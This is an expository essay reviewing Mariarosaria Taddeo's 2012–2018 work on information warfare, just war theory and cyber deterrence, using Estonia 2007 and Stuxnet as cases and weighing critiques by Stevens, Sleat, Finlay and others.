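# Mariarosaria Taddeo on information warfare and cyber deterrence

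## What the 2012 paper says information warfare is

Mariarosaria Taddeo is an Italian philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute who works on the ethics of digital technology in war and defence. Between 2012 and 2018 she published three papers on conflict in cyberspace in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. In *Information Warfare* (2012, vol. 25, no. 1, pp. 105–120), she argues that just war theory, as it stands, does not fit cyber conflict. *The limits of deterrence theory in cyberspace* (vol. 31, no. 3, pp. 339–355) went online in 2017 and into print in 2018. *Deterrence and Norms to Foster Stability in Cyberspace*, which went online on 10 August 2018, is her seven-page introduction to that issue, a special issue on cyber deterrence. In these two papers she argues that deterrence theory, as it stands, does not fit cyber conflict either, and proposes a replacement backed by international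 norms.

Just war theory is a philosophical tradition about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. The entry *War* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places it between realism, which denies that morality applies to war, and pacifism, which denies that any war can be justified. Going to war requires, among other things, a just cause, a legitimate authority and the absence of any less harmful alternative (last resort). During war, soldiers may deliberately attack only military targets (discrimination), and incidental harm to civilians must be proportionate to the military gain.

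In deterrence, a state tries to prevent an attack by using threats to persuade a potential attacker that the attack will fail or do the attacker more harm than good. Taddeo uses "deterrence theory" to mean the ideas about such threats that strategists developed around conventional and nuclear forces.

### Estonia and Stuxnet

Taddeo's work repeatedly refers to two incidents. The first began in April 2007, when the Estonian government started moving a Soviet-era war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and then 22 days of cyberattacks on the president's office, parliament, police, newspapers and banks. Most were distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which the attacker infects many computers with malicious software, links them into a network (a botnet) and makes them all send requests to one website until it fails under the load. *2007 cyber attacks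 on Estonia*, a case study from NATO's centre for strategic communications (StratCom COE), puts the number of hijacked machines at one to two million, in 175 jurisdictions.

The damage was real but limited. Hansabank, the country's biggest bank, shut its online service for more than an hour and lost about $1 million, according to CCDCOE's *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)*, a record that a NATO-linked cyber defence centre keeps. Nothing physical broke. (Taddeo's third paper dates the episode to 2006, a slip.)

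Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, did cause physical damage. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. D'Ascanio (2015) reprinted the story, *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, in a Red Cross casebook. The plant had no internet connection, so the worm had to be carried in on removable drives. It then searched for the industrial controllers that set the speed of the centrifuges. It raised their speed towards the point where the rotors fly apart, waited about 27 days, then slowed them down, while sending the control room normal-looking readings throughout.

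Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, worked from international inspectors' reports and found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable but unproven explanation. The Times, relying on people who took part in the programme, also reported a loss of nearly 1,000 but dated it to the summer of 2010.

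Taddeo writes that Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Bushehr, but Bushehr is a nuclear power station, and the centrifuges were at Natanz. A later book chapter, *Information Warfare and Just War Theory* (Taddeo, 2014), also names Bushehr as the target. The confusion probably arose because the worm did reach Bushehr. The plant's project manager said in BBC News' *Stuxnet worm hits Iran nuclear plant staff computers* that it infected staff members' personal computers but did not harm the plant's operating system. The error does not affect Taddeo's philosophical point, which depends only on code having destroyed machinery somewhere.

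### Why cyberattacks, robots and phones share a heading

Most writers before Taddeo used "information warfare" to mean attacks on an enemy's information systems. She defines it much more broadly, using a method borrowed from Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information with whom she later edited a book on information warfare.

Taddeo uses the method of "levels of abstraction". A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables (the features an observer chooses to track), together with a statement of which aspect of the system is under study. Her example is a glass of wine. A chemist tracks the processes in the liquid, and a drinker tracks taste and bouquet. Neither claims that the wine is nothing more than that. The level makes the point of view explicit and leaves out whatever is irrelevant to it. Levels range from high ones, which give a general view, to low ones, which give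 detail.

Taddeo considers the military use of information technology in general terms, setting aside the differences between tools. Her account covers cyberattacks, robotic weapons and battlefield communications, and she argues that armies deploy all three "with an immediate disruptive intent". She reports that the US army had 150 robotic weapons in Iraq in 2004 and 12,000 robots by 2008, and she describes the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot with a machine gun and an automatic mode in which it can fire without a soldier's approval. At the time, the US army was also testing iPhones and Android phones that would show soldiers drone video and up-to-date maps.

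The phones do not fit that description well. A map may help a unit disrupt the enemy, but it does not itself disrupt anything, let alone immediately. Still, a high level of abstraction always loses something, which is a problem only if the loss matters for the purpose in hand. *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (Floridi 2008) defends the approach as a form of epistemological levelism, an account of how people come to know and describe a system. On this view, Taddeo's grouping is a good one if the things in it raise the same moral problems.

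Taddeo describes three sets of problems, concerning risks, rights and responsibilities, which she calls the "3R problems". The risk is that governments, criminals and terrorists may start more conflicts because the side with the technology suffers so few casualties. The rights at stake are liberty, privacy and anonymity, since attackers can work through civilian computers and governments may respond by watching everyone. Responsibilities are hard to assign because it is not quite clear who answers for what a semi-autonomous weapon does, and because a cyberattacker may be impossible to trace. The 2012 paper is groundwork, and she leaves the solutions to later work.

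### Two definitions

Taddeo starts with a deliberately loose general definition, in which information warfare is the use of information and communication technology, in attack or defence, "to immediately intrude, disrupt, or control the opponent's resources". A thief breaking into a bank's servers would meet this definition, and Taddeo acknowledges that it does not distinguish warfare from crime, terrorism or activism.

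To improve on it, she turns to the ordinary concept of war. She quotes the jurist Oppenheim, who described war as "a contention between two or more states through their armed forces", and adds the conventional view that states use violence to settle who governs a territory. Her refined definition keeps the state but drops territory and makes violence optional.

Its first new clause requires that the technology serve an "offensive or defensive military strategy endorsed by a state". This excludes the thief, the protesters who deface a ministry's website and the terrorist cell. The aim must also be "immediate disruption or control of the enemy's resources". The list no longer includes the verb "intrude", a change Taddeo does not comment on. On a strict reading, a spy who copies files and leaves everything running is therefore no longer waging information warfare.

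The fighting must also take place "within the informational environment". Taddeo means an environment where physical and non-physical things exist side by side, so drones and sentry robots are included. The next clause makes this explicit by allowing agents and targets of both kinds. A worm that wrecks a centrifuge therefore counts, and so does an officer who wipes a database. The last clause lets the level of violence "vary upon circumstances", so an attack can't be ruled out because it hurt no one or because it killed a great many people.

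These later clauses all express what Taddeo calls transversality, meaning that information warfare crosses boundaries that older wars mostly stayed within. She regards this as the "ultimate difference" between information warfare and older wars, and as the source of the ethical problems. Transversality has three forms.

- The environment. Stuxnet is her case here, a digital weapon that did its damage in the physical world.
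- The agents. Software, robots and people can all play an equal part in one operation, as when the SGR-A1 does a sentry's job. The people need not be soldiers, either: a civilian with the right skills can launch a denial-of-service attack.
- The modes of combat. These run from flooding a website to an armed robot firing on a battlefield, so that information warfare is neither violent nor "soft" by nature.

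### Bloodless, cheap and open to civilians

Taddeo then contrasts information warfare with traditional war, and most of her argument rests on this contrast. Traditional war is a heavy commitment, and civil society bears most of the burden. Information warfare can be bloodless, costs less, and requires skills that many civilians already have. She adds that it can also be as bloody as any other war.

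The paper uses "bloodless" in two senses. A drone strike is bloodless only for the army that sends the drone, while flooding a website with traffic may be bloodless for everyone. The first sense supports Taddeo's worry that governments will go to war more lightly. Her case against the principle of last resort depends on the second, because only that sense gives any reason to think an attack might be a humane alternative to war. The paper puts drones and denial-of-service attacks under one heading, so a reader can easily confuse the two senses.

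Each of her two main examples also has only some of the remaining features. The attacks on Estonia were fairly crude, and civilians could join in, but they destroyed nothing. Stuxnet destroyed machinery, but no civilian working alone could have made it. According to the Times, the US National Security Agency and a secret Israeli unit wrote the code, and the Americans tested it on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered, spreading the work over several national laboratories. This may still have been cheaper than an air raid, but the most destructive cyberattack on record as of 2010 depended on two very capable states, which fits badly with Taddeo's claim that the power to launch cyberattacks, unlike diplomatic power, needs no other power behind it.

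### Stevens's reply

Tim Stevens, of King's College London, replied to the paper in the same journal. His short response, *On Information Warfare*, appeared online in 2012 and in print in 2013 (volume 26, pages 221–225). He calls the definition useful and agrees that warfare has shifted towards the non-physical, but he makes three criticisms.

One objection is that the armed forces had already dropped the term "information warfare". They had moved propaganda under "information operations" and "influence", and the technical side under labels such as "computer network operations". As early as 2007, the analyst Martin Libicki had noted the US Defense Department's "official abandonment" of the phrase. Stevens suggests that a philosopher who wants to advise soldiers should use terms they still use.

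Stevens also thinks that counting drones as information warfare stretches Taddeo's definition too far. Libicki had proposed a much narrower definition, the use of information to attack information. By that standard, a drone is an agent of information warfare only in a "secondary and attenuated sense", for instance when it is used to frighten a population. Stevens attributes this problem to "a few problematic exemplars" and sees no serious weakness in Taddeo's definition.

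Stevens's last worry is about the word "domain". Governments had begun calling cyberspace the fifth domain of war, after land, sea, air and space, and a domain is something one has dominion over. The label makes many different networks and uses seem like a single territory that a state must control. He fears that a single, all-embracing concept of information warfare would encourage the same thinking.

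Taddeo's 2014 chapter defends the broad definition in a way that bears on the drones. It argues that ethics should attend first to the purpose for which armies use information technology, and only then to the particular tool. Taddeo points out that just war theory applies to swords, guns and nuclear weapons alike, so long as those who use them mean to inflict physical damage. She argues that principles for information warfare should likewise cover every means of waging it. She grants that a virus and a robot raise different problems and asks the reader to be patient.

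This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that different weapons always need different ethics. But purpose may not be what unites her group, since an army that bombs a railway also means to disrupt its enemy's resources. In both of her definitions, information warfare differs from the bombing in its technology, that is, its tool. The parallel with swords and guns also helps Stevens as much as it helps her, because a drone's missile is meant to inflict physical damage, so by her own account just war theory already covers it. The chapter makes no concession on "domain" and opens by describing cyberspace as the fifth domain in which states may wage war.

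### Whose war is it?

It is also hard to see how the 2012 paper's definition of information warfare can cover the civilian attacker the paper describes. Taddeo included the state in her refined definition to exclude criminals, activists and terrorists, and she explains the clause strictly, saying that information warfare is a state's activity "performed through a state's military forces". Yet she also imagines a "nerd guy sitting in his room" who blows up a distant nuclear plant. She treats the example lightly but takes its consequences seriously. The line between civil society and the military blurs, civilians may have to answer for acts of combat, and armies may come to see civilian networks, or even supplies of food and water, as legitimate targets.

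The 2007 attacks on Estonia, one of Taddeo's own opening examples, easily meet the general definition, but they meet the refined one only if someone can show that a state endorsed them. According to the NATO StratCom COE study, the individuals who attacked Estonia apparently acted on their own and with their own resources, although the second, more sophisticated wave was professionally organised. Ottis (2008), in *Analysis of the 2007 Cyber Attacks against Estonia*, saw some direct and many indirect signs of state support. Russia denied any part in the attacks, and according to the CCDCOE record, no evidence connects the Kremlin to them.

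The best fix is to keep Taddeo's clause and drop her explanation of it. A strategy "endorsed by a state" can include civilians whom the state recruits, pays or directs, so most of what she says about civilians still holds, though the clause excludes volunteers who act alone. But whether an attack counts as information warfare would then depend on who backed it, and Taddeo has already warned, under the heading of responsibilities, that this may be impossible to find out.

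## Just war theory applied to cyberattacks, 2012 to 2018

Taddeo ends the 2012 paper by testing just war theory against the kind of conflict she has defined. John Arquilla, an American defence analyst, had doubted the fit before her. In 1998 he wrote that information war had left a good part of the theory "in tatters", in a passage that Taddeo quotes in her 2014 chapter. He thought preventive war was becoming easier to contemplate, which strained the idea that a war needs a right purpose. He also thought the demand for a legitimate authority was losing its meaning because small groups could now wage war, and that attacks that are easy to launch and disrupt more than they destroy weaken the case for keeping war as a last resort.

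Taddeo thinks the principles of just war theory are correct, but that problems arise when people apply them to conflicts that may involve no bloodshed and no soldiers. Her 2012 paper examines the principles of last resort and discrimination. Her 2014 chapter adds the principle that a war must do more good than harm.

### The bloodless first strike

Taddeo imagines two states on bad terms, one of which could end the tension by launching a cyberattack on the other's information infrastructure. The attack would kill nobody and could remove the danger of a conventional war for the foreseeable future. Yet just war theory treats it as an act of war and forbids it as a first strike. The state must therefore either do wrong now or probably fight a bloody war later, an impasse Taddeo calls "quite dramatic".

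The 2012 paper conflates two rules in this case. Last resort requires a state to try peaceful alternatives before going to war. The requirement to wait for an attack comes instead from just cause, which, as Taddeo notes in 2014, permits war only in self-defence. The state in her example might negotiate for ten years, satisfy last resort, and still have no right to strike. Last resort alone may even favour the cyberattack, and she grants that it can support "soft" attacks as an alternative to bloodshed. She cautions that even a soft attack aims to disrupt and that this must be given some weight, but in 2012 she does not settle how much.

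The government in the story also knows, as no real government does, that the strike will calm the dispute rather than inflame it, that war is otherwise likely, and that nobody will be hurt. Luciano Floridi questions the last assumption in a talk printed in Glorioso and Osula's *1st Workshop on Ethics of Cyber Conflict Proceedings* (2014). He warns that the bloodlessness of cyberwar may be an illusion, because interfering with hospital and airport computers can easily kill people, though less visibly than bombs do.

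Taddeo concedes in a footnote that the difficulty comes from the absence of bloodshed, not from the informational nature of the strike. It would arise wherever a bloodless first strike could prevent a bloody war. A ship that cut an undersea cable, for example, would raise the same problem. This makes the case harder for a just war theorist to dismiss as a technical curiosity. It also suggests that a solution should address bloodlessness, and that a new ethics of information may be the wrong tool. The 2014 chapter repeats the case almost word for word but omits the footnote.

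If soft cyberattacks are classified as espionage, the principle of last resort does not apply to them, because a state that spies has not struck first. Taddeo objects that just war theory would then cover only part of modern warfare, because armies combine cyberattacks with physical ones. Her example is Operation Orchard, Israel's 2007 air strike on Syria, in which the Israelis may have used a program called Suter to hide their aircraft from Syrian radar. She argues that this cyberattack was part of an act of war. She contrasts it with a June 2011 operation in which the British intelligence service MI6 got into an al-Qaeda online magazine and replaced its bomb-making instructions with cupcake recipes. She calls this pure espionage and concludes that the ethics of war needs a framework flexible enough to cover both.

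The contrast is less helpful than it looks, because MI6 sabotaged the magazine as well as reading it, which is close to what Taddeo's own definition calls disrupting an enemy's resources. A traditional just war theorist can already handle Suter by judging it as part of the air raid it served. The hard case is a disruptive attack that stands alone and hurts nobody, and here the law is unsettled too. Durante (2014), in *Violence, Just Cyber War and Information*, lists four legal tests for whether a cyberattack counts as a use of force, taken from an article by Michael Gervais. The tests concern how the attacker delivers it, whether it hits critical infrastructure, whether it directly causes physical destruction, injury or death, and whether its foreseeable consequences resemble those of a conventional attack. Taddeo's imaginary strike could easily fail the test of direct physical harm and pass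 the one about infrastructure.

Just war theory fits information warfare awkwardly, partly because of how Taddeo defines information warfare. Her definition includes attacks that harm no one, while the theory is about when people may kill one another.

### Hidden combatants

Cyberattacks also make the principle of discrimination harder to apply. Taddeo quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer's formula that soldiers may target only people "engaged in harm". In older wars, a uniform usually showed who they were. Terrorism and guerrilla warfare had already weakened the link between being a civilian and being a non-combatant, and cyberattacks weaken it further because civilians can launch them from home.

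She presents the result as a dilemma. A state that respects the principle must find the combatants hiding among civilians. That could justify surveillance of the entire population, with a loss of privacy and anonymity, and even the persecution of groups officials have profiled as dangerous. If the state drops the principle, it allows its soldiers to treat everyone and everything they meet as possibly hostile, and violence spreads through all of civil society.

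Both dangers are real, but a state can avoid both. The principle of discrimination restricts whom an army may attack. An army that can't tell which civilians are hackers can comply by leaving the doubtful ones alone, which may put it at a disadvantage but requires no spying. The argument also conflates two populations. Mass surveillance falls mostly on a state's own residents, while discrimination chiefly protects people on the enemy's side. A government that watches its citizens to catch the attackers among them is doing police work, and whether that is justified hardly depends on the ethics of war. The argument is still sound as a political warning that governments may use the threat of cyberattacks to excuse surveillance they would otherwise struggle to defend.

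### A moral claim for databases

Taddeo gave her answer in the 2014 chapter and in a journal article, *Just Information Warfare*, which appeared in print in 2016. She argues that just war theory is too centred on human beings. It protects human rights but gives no moral consideration to anything non-human, whereas information warfare often targets databases, networks and software.

Taddeo illustrates the gap with an autonomous virus that roams the web, picks its targets by criteria its designers have set, and attacks without anyone's approval. It is unclear whether the wrongdoer is the virus, its designer, the agency that deployed it or the person who released it. It is also unclear whether the victim is the computer system alone or the system and its users, and whose rights are at stake. She mostly sets aside the question about the wrongdoer and concentrates on the victim.

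Taddeo accepts the principle of more good than harm, which requires a war's good to outweigh its harm, but she objects to counting only casualties and physical damage as harm. By that measure, a cyberattack that causes neither always satisfies the principle. An army could erase a database of rare historical records and be judged to have done no harm.

To replace it, she turns to Floridi's information ethics. She quotes his claim that everything that exists, understood as information, has a "minimal, initial, overridable, equal right to exist and develop". Her examples are the Colosseum, Jane Austen's writings, a human being and a piece of software. All of them belong to what Floridi calls the infosphere, which is much bigger than the internet and includes rocks and trees. The theory judges an action by its effects on whatever it is done to, and ultimately by its effects on the infosphere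 as a whole.

In this theory, evil is "entropy", meaning the destruction or corruption of informational things. Burning a library and wiping a server both cause it. This sense of the word is unrelated to its meaning in physics or in the mathematics of communication. Under Floridi's four principles, which he numbers from zero, people ought (0) not to cause entropy in the infosphere, (1) to prevent it, (2) to remove it, and (3) to help informational things, and the infosphere as a whole, to flourish.

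The claims are equal only at the start. They give way when they conflict with those of more valuable things, and something that causes entropy can lose its claim altogether, so that others have a duty to stop or remove it. From this Taddeo derives three principles for a just information war:

- A state may wage it only against entities that endanger or disrupt the well-being of the infosphere.
- It should do so to preserve that well-being.
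- It must not do so to promote that well-being.

She compares the permitted role to that of the police, who act when someone has committed a crime or is about to, and who do not try to beautify the city or improve its laws. Under information ethics, everyone should help the infosphere flourish, but she still forbids wars meant to improve it because she sees war as a kind of disruption, which can never make things flourish. She considers it at best a "bitter medicine" against something worse.

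### What the new principles change

The principles are supposed to resolve the deadlock over last resort. Taddeo concludes that a state may launch a cyberattack early to avoid a conventional war, which would cause far more entropy. The cyberattack must be proportionate and must not cause more entropy than the state is trying to remove.

This works only if the other state is already a legitimate target. In the original story, the two states had tense relations, but there was no evidence that the second had disrupted anything or was about to. If tension is enough to make a state a "malicious" entity, each side can say the same of the other, and both may strike first. Otherwise, the principles forbid the strike, as the old theory did. The police comparison supports this stricter reading, under which the deadlock remains whenever the danger is probable but not imminent.

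Taddeo weighs a war's good against its harm by comparing the state of the infosphere before and after it. A just war must not leave more entropy than there was before it began. This test rightly counts an erased archive as a loss. But she offers no unit for adding up lost files, ruined buildings and dead people, and without one the comparison gives a commander little guidance.

Of the just war principles, Taddeo changes discrimination most. She replaces the line between soldiers and civilians with one between licit and illicit targets, and any entities that increase evil in the infosphere are licit targets, "be they military or civilian". Part of this is less radical than it sounds, because protection under existing law already depends partly on what an object is used for. In the same proceedings, edited by Glorioso and Osula, the lawyer Bill Boothby explains that the law protects objects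 whose nature, location, purpose or use does not contribute to military action.

The more radical part is worrying. The hijacked computers in a botnet increase entropy without their owners knowing. Disabling them may be acceptable, but one of them might run equipment in a clinic. And because Taddeo's information warfare includes armed drones, the principle, read literally, would let a state use one against a civilian whose only offence was wiping a server. Proportionality would presumably rule this out. If so, civilians would depend on proportionality for the protection that their civilian status used to give them.

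The new line also doesn't help anyone find the attackers. The chapter omits the surveillance half of the 2012 dilemma. In *An Analysis for a Just Cyber Warfare*, her paper in the proceedings edited by Glorioso and Osula, Taddeo restates that half but places it outside the paper's scope and refers the reader to the 2012 paper, which offers no solution.

### Durante's defence

Massimo Durante, a legal philosopher at the University of Turin, also builds on Floridi. In his view, a cyberattack seizes an entity's role as a source of information. The attacker may destroy the source, as in wrecking a computing system, or exploit it, making it give out something different from what it would have if left alone. His examples of exploitation include intruding into a system, spying, torture and propaganda. An account of cyberwar limited to destruction would miss all of these, and he expects exploitation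 to become a steady part of international politics.

He supports this with a broad idea of violence borrowed from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, in which people act violently when they act as if they were alone in the world and everyone else were there only to receive the action. Physical force can reduce a victim from an agent to a recipient in this way, and so can corrupting what the victim knows or can communicate.

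Durante tries to show which attacks are serious enough to justify force. In the version that Glorioso and Osula published, he adapts the idea that some rights, such as security and subsistence (food, shelter, clean water), are basic because people need them to exercise all the others. He argues that a source of information deserves the same protection if people could not exercise their other rights without it, and that defending such a source is a legitimate reason for war. He leaves open how far this justification extends and in what circumstances it applies.

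This idea is promising and better than anything in Taddeo's three principles for telling grave attacks from trivial ones. But its force comes from human rights. The source of information matters because of what people can do with it, so the argument doesn't need the claim that the source has a moral standing of its own. Durante also disagrees with Taddeo about prevention. He thinks just cyberwar will follow Thomas Hobbes's tradition of preventive self-defence and help to build the international order, whereas she limits it to restoring things as they were.

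### When a cyberattack gives cause for war

In *Just cyber war* (2017), Sleat, a political theorist at the University of Sheffield, asks whether cyberwar requires new ethical principles or whether just war theory is still adequate. He approaches this by asking whether a cyberattack can be a casus belli, an act that gives its victim a just cause for war. He also critically examines recent attempts to build a separate theory of just information warfare.

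His question exposes a weakness in Taddeo's principles. Suppose one virus deletes every selfie in the world and another disables a power grid. Both damage the infosphere. If one counts only the things destroyed, the selfie virus may well be worse, yet it would be absurd to go to war over selfies.

Taddeo's principles lack a threshold of gravity. Just war theory holds that some wrongs are too small to fight over, but her first principle makes a target of anything that endangers or disrupts the infosphere, which includes a great deal of petty vandalism. The same objection applies to Durante's claim that an attack which damages or deletes a source of information "patently rises to the level of warfare", since that description covers deleting a selfie.

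The principles also leave out politics. Political communities fight wars over such things as territory, independence and who governs, and a theory of just war ought to explain when a community may take up arms for them. Taddeo's principles are framed in terms of entities and the infosphere, with no mention of peoples or governments, and they distinguish an invader from a dangerous piece of software only by the amount of entropy each causes.

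Taddeo has a partial answer to these objections. She wrote in 2014 that information ethics is only a "minimal starting point", which other moral perspectives can enrich, and that equal initial claims do not mean equal value. In her account, a thing's value depends on what it can contribute to the flourishing of the infosphere, so she could rank the power grid far above the selfies.

But this reply concedes too much. The grid matters more because people need it for heat, water and medical care. Once a theorist adds that consideration, it settles the case regardless of the selfies' initial claim to exist. If the theorist instead ranks things strictly by their contribution to the infosphere, the results are alarming, since nothing in the 2014 chapter prevents a great digital library from outranking a village. Taddeo's three principles, the part of the theory that a government would have to apply,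 also contain none of the promised enrichment.

A simpler approach is to keep just war theory and ask whether an attack damages vital human interests. A cyberattack can then give cause for war if it harms people as bombs would, because the means are irrelevant. Data can matter enormously on this view, as a country's medical records do, but only because people depend on it. Erasing the historical archive would probably fall below the threshold, which seems right because it would be a serious wrong but would not justify killing. Counting the harm to people who value the archive can answer Taddeo's complaint that the old accounting ignores it.

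### Finlay on violence

Finlay (2018), in *Just War, Cyber War, and the Concept of Violence*, also applies just war theory, but only to some cyberattacks. He thinks "war" is a poor starting point because theorists disagree about what it means even when no computers are involved. He argues that just war theory is concerned with violence, both as the wrong that calls for a response and as the response itself, so he asks which cyberattacks are violent.

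The ordinary idea of violence as sudden, physical force seems to exclude cyberattacks. But it also seems to exclude slow poisoning, which involves no force or noise and which most people would still call a violent way to kill. Defining violence by its harmful consequences is too broad, since poverty and neglect also ruin lives. Finlay proposes that a violent agent intends both to inflict destructive harm and to use a technique that stops the target from escaping or defending itself. A thrown spear reflects both intentions, because its point wounds and its speed leaves the target little time to dodge.

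Stuxnet fits this definition almost perfectly, since its false readings gave the operators no reason to step in. The selfie virus is harder to classify. It destroys and may do so by stealth, so applying the definition requires a further judgement about how serious the destruction is. Finlay has a threshold of severity in mind, and he allows that an attack that damaged only information could meet it in a society that depends heavily on information. He is thus closer to Taddeo on the value of data than his starting point suggests. But he reserves just war theory for violent cyberattacks and leaves a wide range of others outside it, which Taddeo had resisted doing when she rejected the espionage label.

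### Which problems remain

If just war theory still applies to cyberattacks, and judges them by the harm they do to vital human interests, most of the last-resort problem goes away. Sleat asks whether a cyberattack can give its victim cause for war, while Taddeo asks when a state may launch one, but the same measure of harm can be used to answer both questions. An attack that would gravely damage vital interests is not a mild alternative to war, so the usual restrictions apply to it. Last resort was not meant to restrain attacks that fall well short of that. These may still be wrong, because they violate another state's sovereignty or recklessly gamble on how it will react, and they still need rules. Taddeo's complaint keeps some of its force, because a state that disrupts its neighbours every week without hurting anyone escapes just war theory almost entirely.

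The discrimination problem remains unsolved. Considering vital human interests helps to decide how bad an attack is, but neither this nor information ethics helps to identify which of a million computer users launched it. The problem is a lack of evidence, which a better theory of value won't fix.

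## Why Taddeo rejected deterrence theory for cyberspace, and her replacement, 2017 to 2018

A state that can't tell who attacked it will struggle to deter the next attack, and this problem is central to Taddeo's case against deterrence theory. In *The limits of deterrence theory in cyberspace*, she argues that the theory's limits online are "not trivial", because cyber conflict differs fundamentally from the conflicts the theory was made for. The paper rejects approaches she thinks inadequate and leaves a new theory "still to be developed". *How to Deter in Cyberspace* (Taddeo, 2018), a short paper for a Helsinki centre that helps governments counter hybrid threats, restates the argument and presents the new theory.

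Taddeo thinks both sides of the debate over cyber deterrence wrongly assume that deterring a cyberattack must work like deterring bombs and missiles. Some analysts held that deterrence is impossible in cyberspace because deterrence theory does not fit it, while others held that it is possible because the theory does fit.

### Three connected parts

*How to Deter* reprints a diagram from the 2017 paper that divides deterrence theory into three parts: attribution, defence and retaliation, and credible signalling. The defender must identify its opponent. It can then discourage an attack by defending itself so well that attacking looks pointless, which other writers call denial, or by threatening to retaliate, which they call punishment. It must also communicate the threat credibly. The threat should be proportionate to the planned damage, but severe enough to outweigh what the attacker hopes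 to gain.

Each part depends on the others. A state can't threaten an opponent it can't identify, and its threats aren't credible if it lacks the means to carry them out. Taddeo also expects a state to respond less severely the longer it takes to identify its attacker.

She overstates one of these connections. *How to Deter* claims that a lack of attribution leaves even defence "without a target", but a firewall works the same way whoever is attacking. In a footnote to *The Challenges of Cyber Deterrence*, the 2019 book version of the 2017 paper, Taddeo concedes that deterrence by defence may not need attribution. She insists in the same footnote that deterrence by retaliation does need it, which creates a difficulty for the theory she proposed in 2018.

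### Why the parts fail online

Attackers often work in stages, through machines in many countries, using code that several people wrote or stole. Investigators may find the malicious program, the infected machines and even the country the attack came from, but still not know who was responsible, because the attacker may have chosen that route to mislead them. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, gives an example in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2016/17). Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

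Taddeo is even more critical of deterrence by defence. She considers it "guaranteed to be ineffective" because every system has weaknesses, and an attacker with enough time, means and determination will find them. She adds that stopping a cyberattack very rarely defeats the adversary. That is true but an odd objection, since deterrence succeeds if the attack never happens. Nye agrees that the best military and intelligence hackers will get through most defences, but he thinks defence still deters many others by using up their time and money.

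Taddeo thinks retaliation can work but may escalate a conflict, because people can copy, alter and reuse cyber weapons much more easily than other arms. Her example is Stuxnet, which spread from Iran to computers in Azerbaijan, Indonesia, India, Pakistan and the United States. This shows that its makers lost control of where the worm went, but not that a conflict escalated, which would require a government to hit back harder.

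She thinks signalling fails because a state's reputation may not match its abilities. Governments dislike publicising the attacks they suffer, especially those they failed to stop, so outsiders can't judge how strong they are. Lonsdale (2017), in *Warfighting for Cyber Deterrence*, adds that some cyber weapons work only once, because the victim can repair the flaw they exploit. But he thinks states can advertise their strength by setting up cyber commands, holding public exercises, or leaving harmless code in an opponent's network.

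### Hit back first, deter later

Taddeo's replacement also has three parts: target identification, retaliation and demonstration. The defender identifies the system an attack is coming from and damages it, without needing to know who is behind the attack. This demonstrates to the attacker that the defender can and will retaliate. She thinks defensive AI systems can already identify targets and retaliate against them.

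She does not expect this to stop the first attack. The attacker has a good chance of succeeding and staying anonymous, so no proportionate threat will dissuade it. But retaliation "will deter the next round of attacks coming from the same opponent", and over time the defender gains a reputation that makes its threats believable. Deterrence must therefore shift "from threatening to prevailing".

Taddeo leaves defence out of her new theory because she accepts Harknett and Goldman's (2016) description of cyberspace as an environment of persistent offence. Defenders there can succeed for a while if they keep adapting, but they can't win strategically because the attacks keep coming. Taddeo concludes that attacking has the lasting advantage and that retaliation is more effective than defence.

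The premise has two weaknesses. First, attacks may persist because they are cheap to attempt, even if most achieve little. Second, Lonsdale doubts that attackers have an overwhelming advantage, though he cites figures that favour them, such as a virus of 125 lines against security software of more than 10 million. Stuxnet supports his doubt because it reportedly cost about $300 million, and the centrifuges it destroyed made up only 11.5% of the plant's capacity, when inspectors put the normal failure rate at 10%.

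The premise also fits badly with her conclusion, because if attacks will continue whatever the defender does, it is hard to see why retaliation should stop the next round. A February 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, accepts persistent offence but rejects deterrence as the basis of British cyber strategy. It recommends continuous campaigns of related cyber operations instead.

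A defender that uses a one-shot weapon as a demonstration may not be able to use it again. Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, also point out that the usual explanation of how reputations sustain deterrence assumes repeated encounters that others can observe. If a defender retaliates secretly, only the attacker who suffers the retaliation learns from it. And a defender that never learns who attacked it can't tell whether the next attack comes from the same opponent, so it can't know whether its demonstration worked.

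### A worked example

The effect of target identification can be illustrated with invented numbers, which come from none of these authors. Suppose the attacker gains 10 from an attack. If the defender identifies the attacker, it has a 0.8 chance of retaliating, and the attacker loses 40 if it does. The attacker's expected loss is the chance of identification times 0.8 times 40. Deterrence holds if this exceeds 10.

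| What the defender identifies | Chance of identification | Chance of retaliation | Loss to attacker | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker | 0.9 | 0.8 | 40 | 28.8 |
| The attacker | 0.2 | 0.8 | 40 | 6.4 |
| A hijacked machine | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 3.6 |

The attack is clearly not worthwhile when attribution is good, but it becomes worthwhile when the chance of attribution falls to 0.2. Only a punishment above 62.5 would then restore deterrence. That is more than six times what the attack was worth, so it may well be disproportionate, and an attacker may not believe that anyone would carry it out.

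Britain's nuclear doctrine makes a threat of this kind, suggesting that a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear posture and cyber threats* (2024) reports that cyberattacks on the country had surged over the previous decade and attributes this partly to the threat's lack of credibility. However, most of those attacks were presumably too small for the threat to cover.

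However, deterrence can work without certain attribution. A punishment of 40 deters this attacker as long as the chance of identification is above about 0.31, whereas Taddeo's account of deterrence theory requires the defender to identify its opponent "with certainty".

The last row of the table shows her alternative when the attacking system is a hijacked machine worth 5 to the attacker. The defender is now very likely to find its target, but the expected cost is lower than before because the attacker has so little to lose. Demonstration doesn't help much, since even a perfect reputation for retaliating would raise the 0.8 to 1 and the cost to 4.5, less than half of what the attack is worth. Target identification thus avoids the question of who attacked, but it usually punishes the attacker much less.

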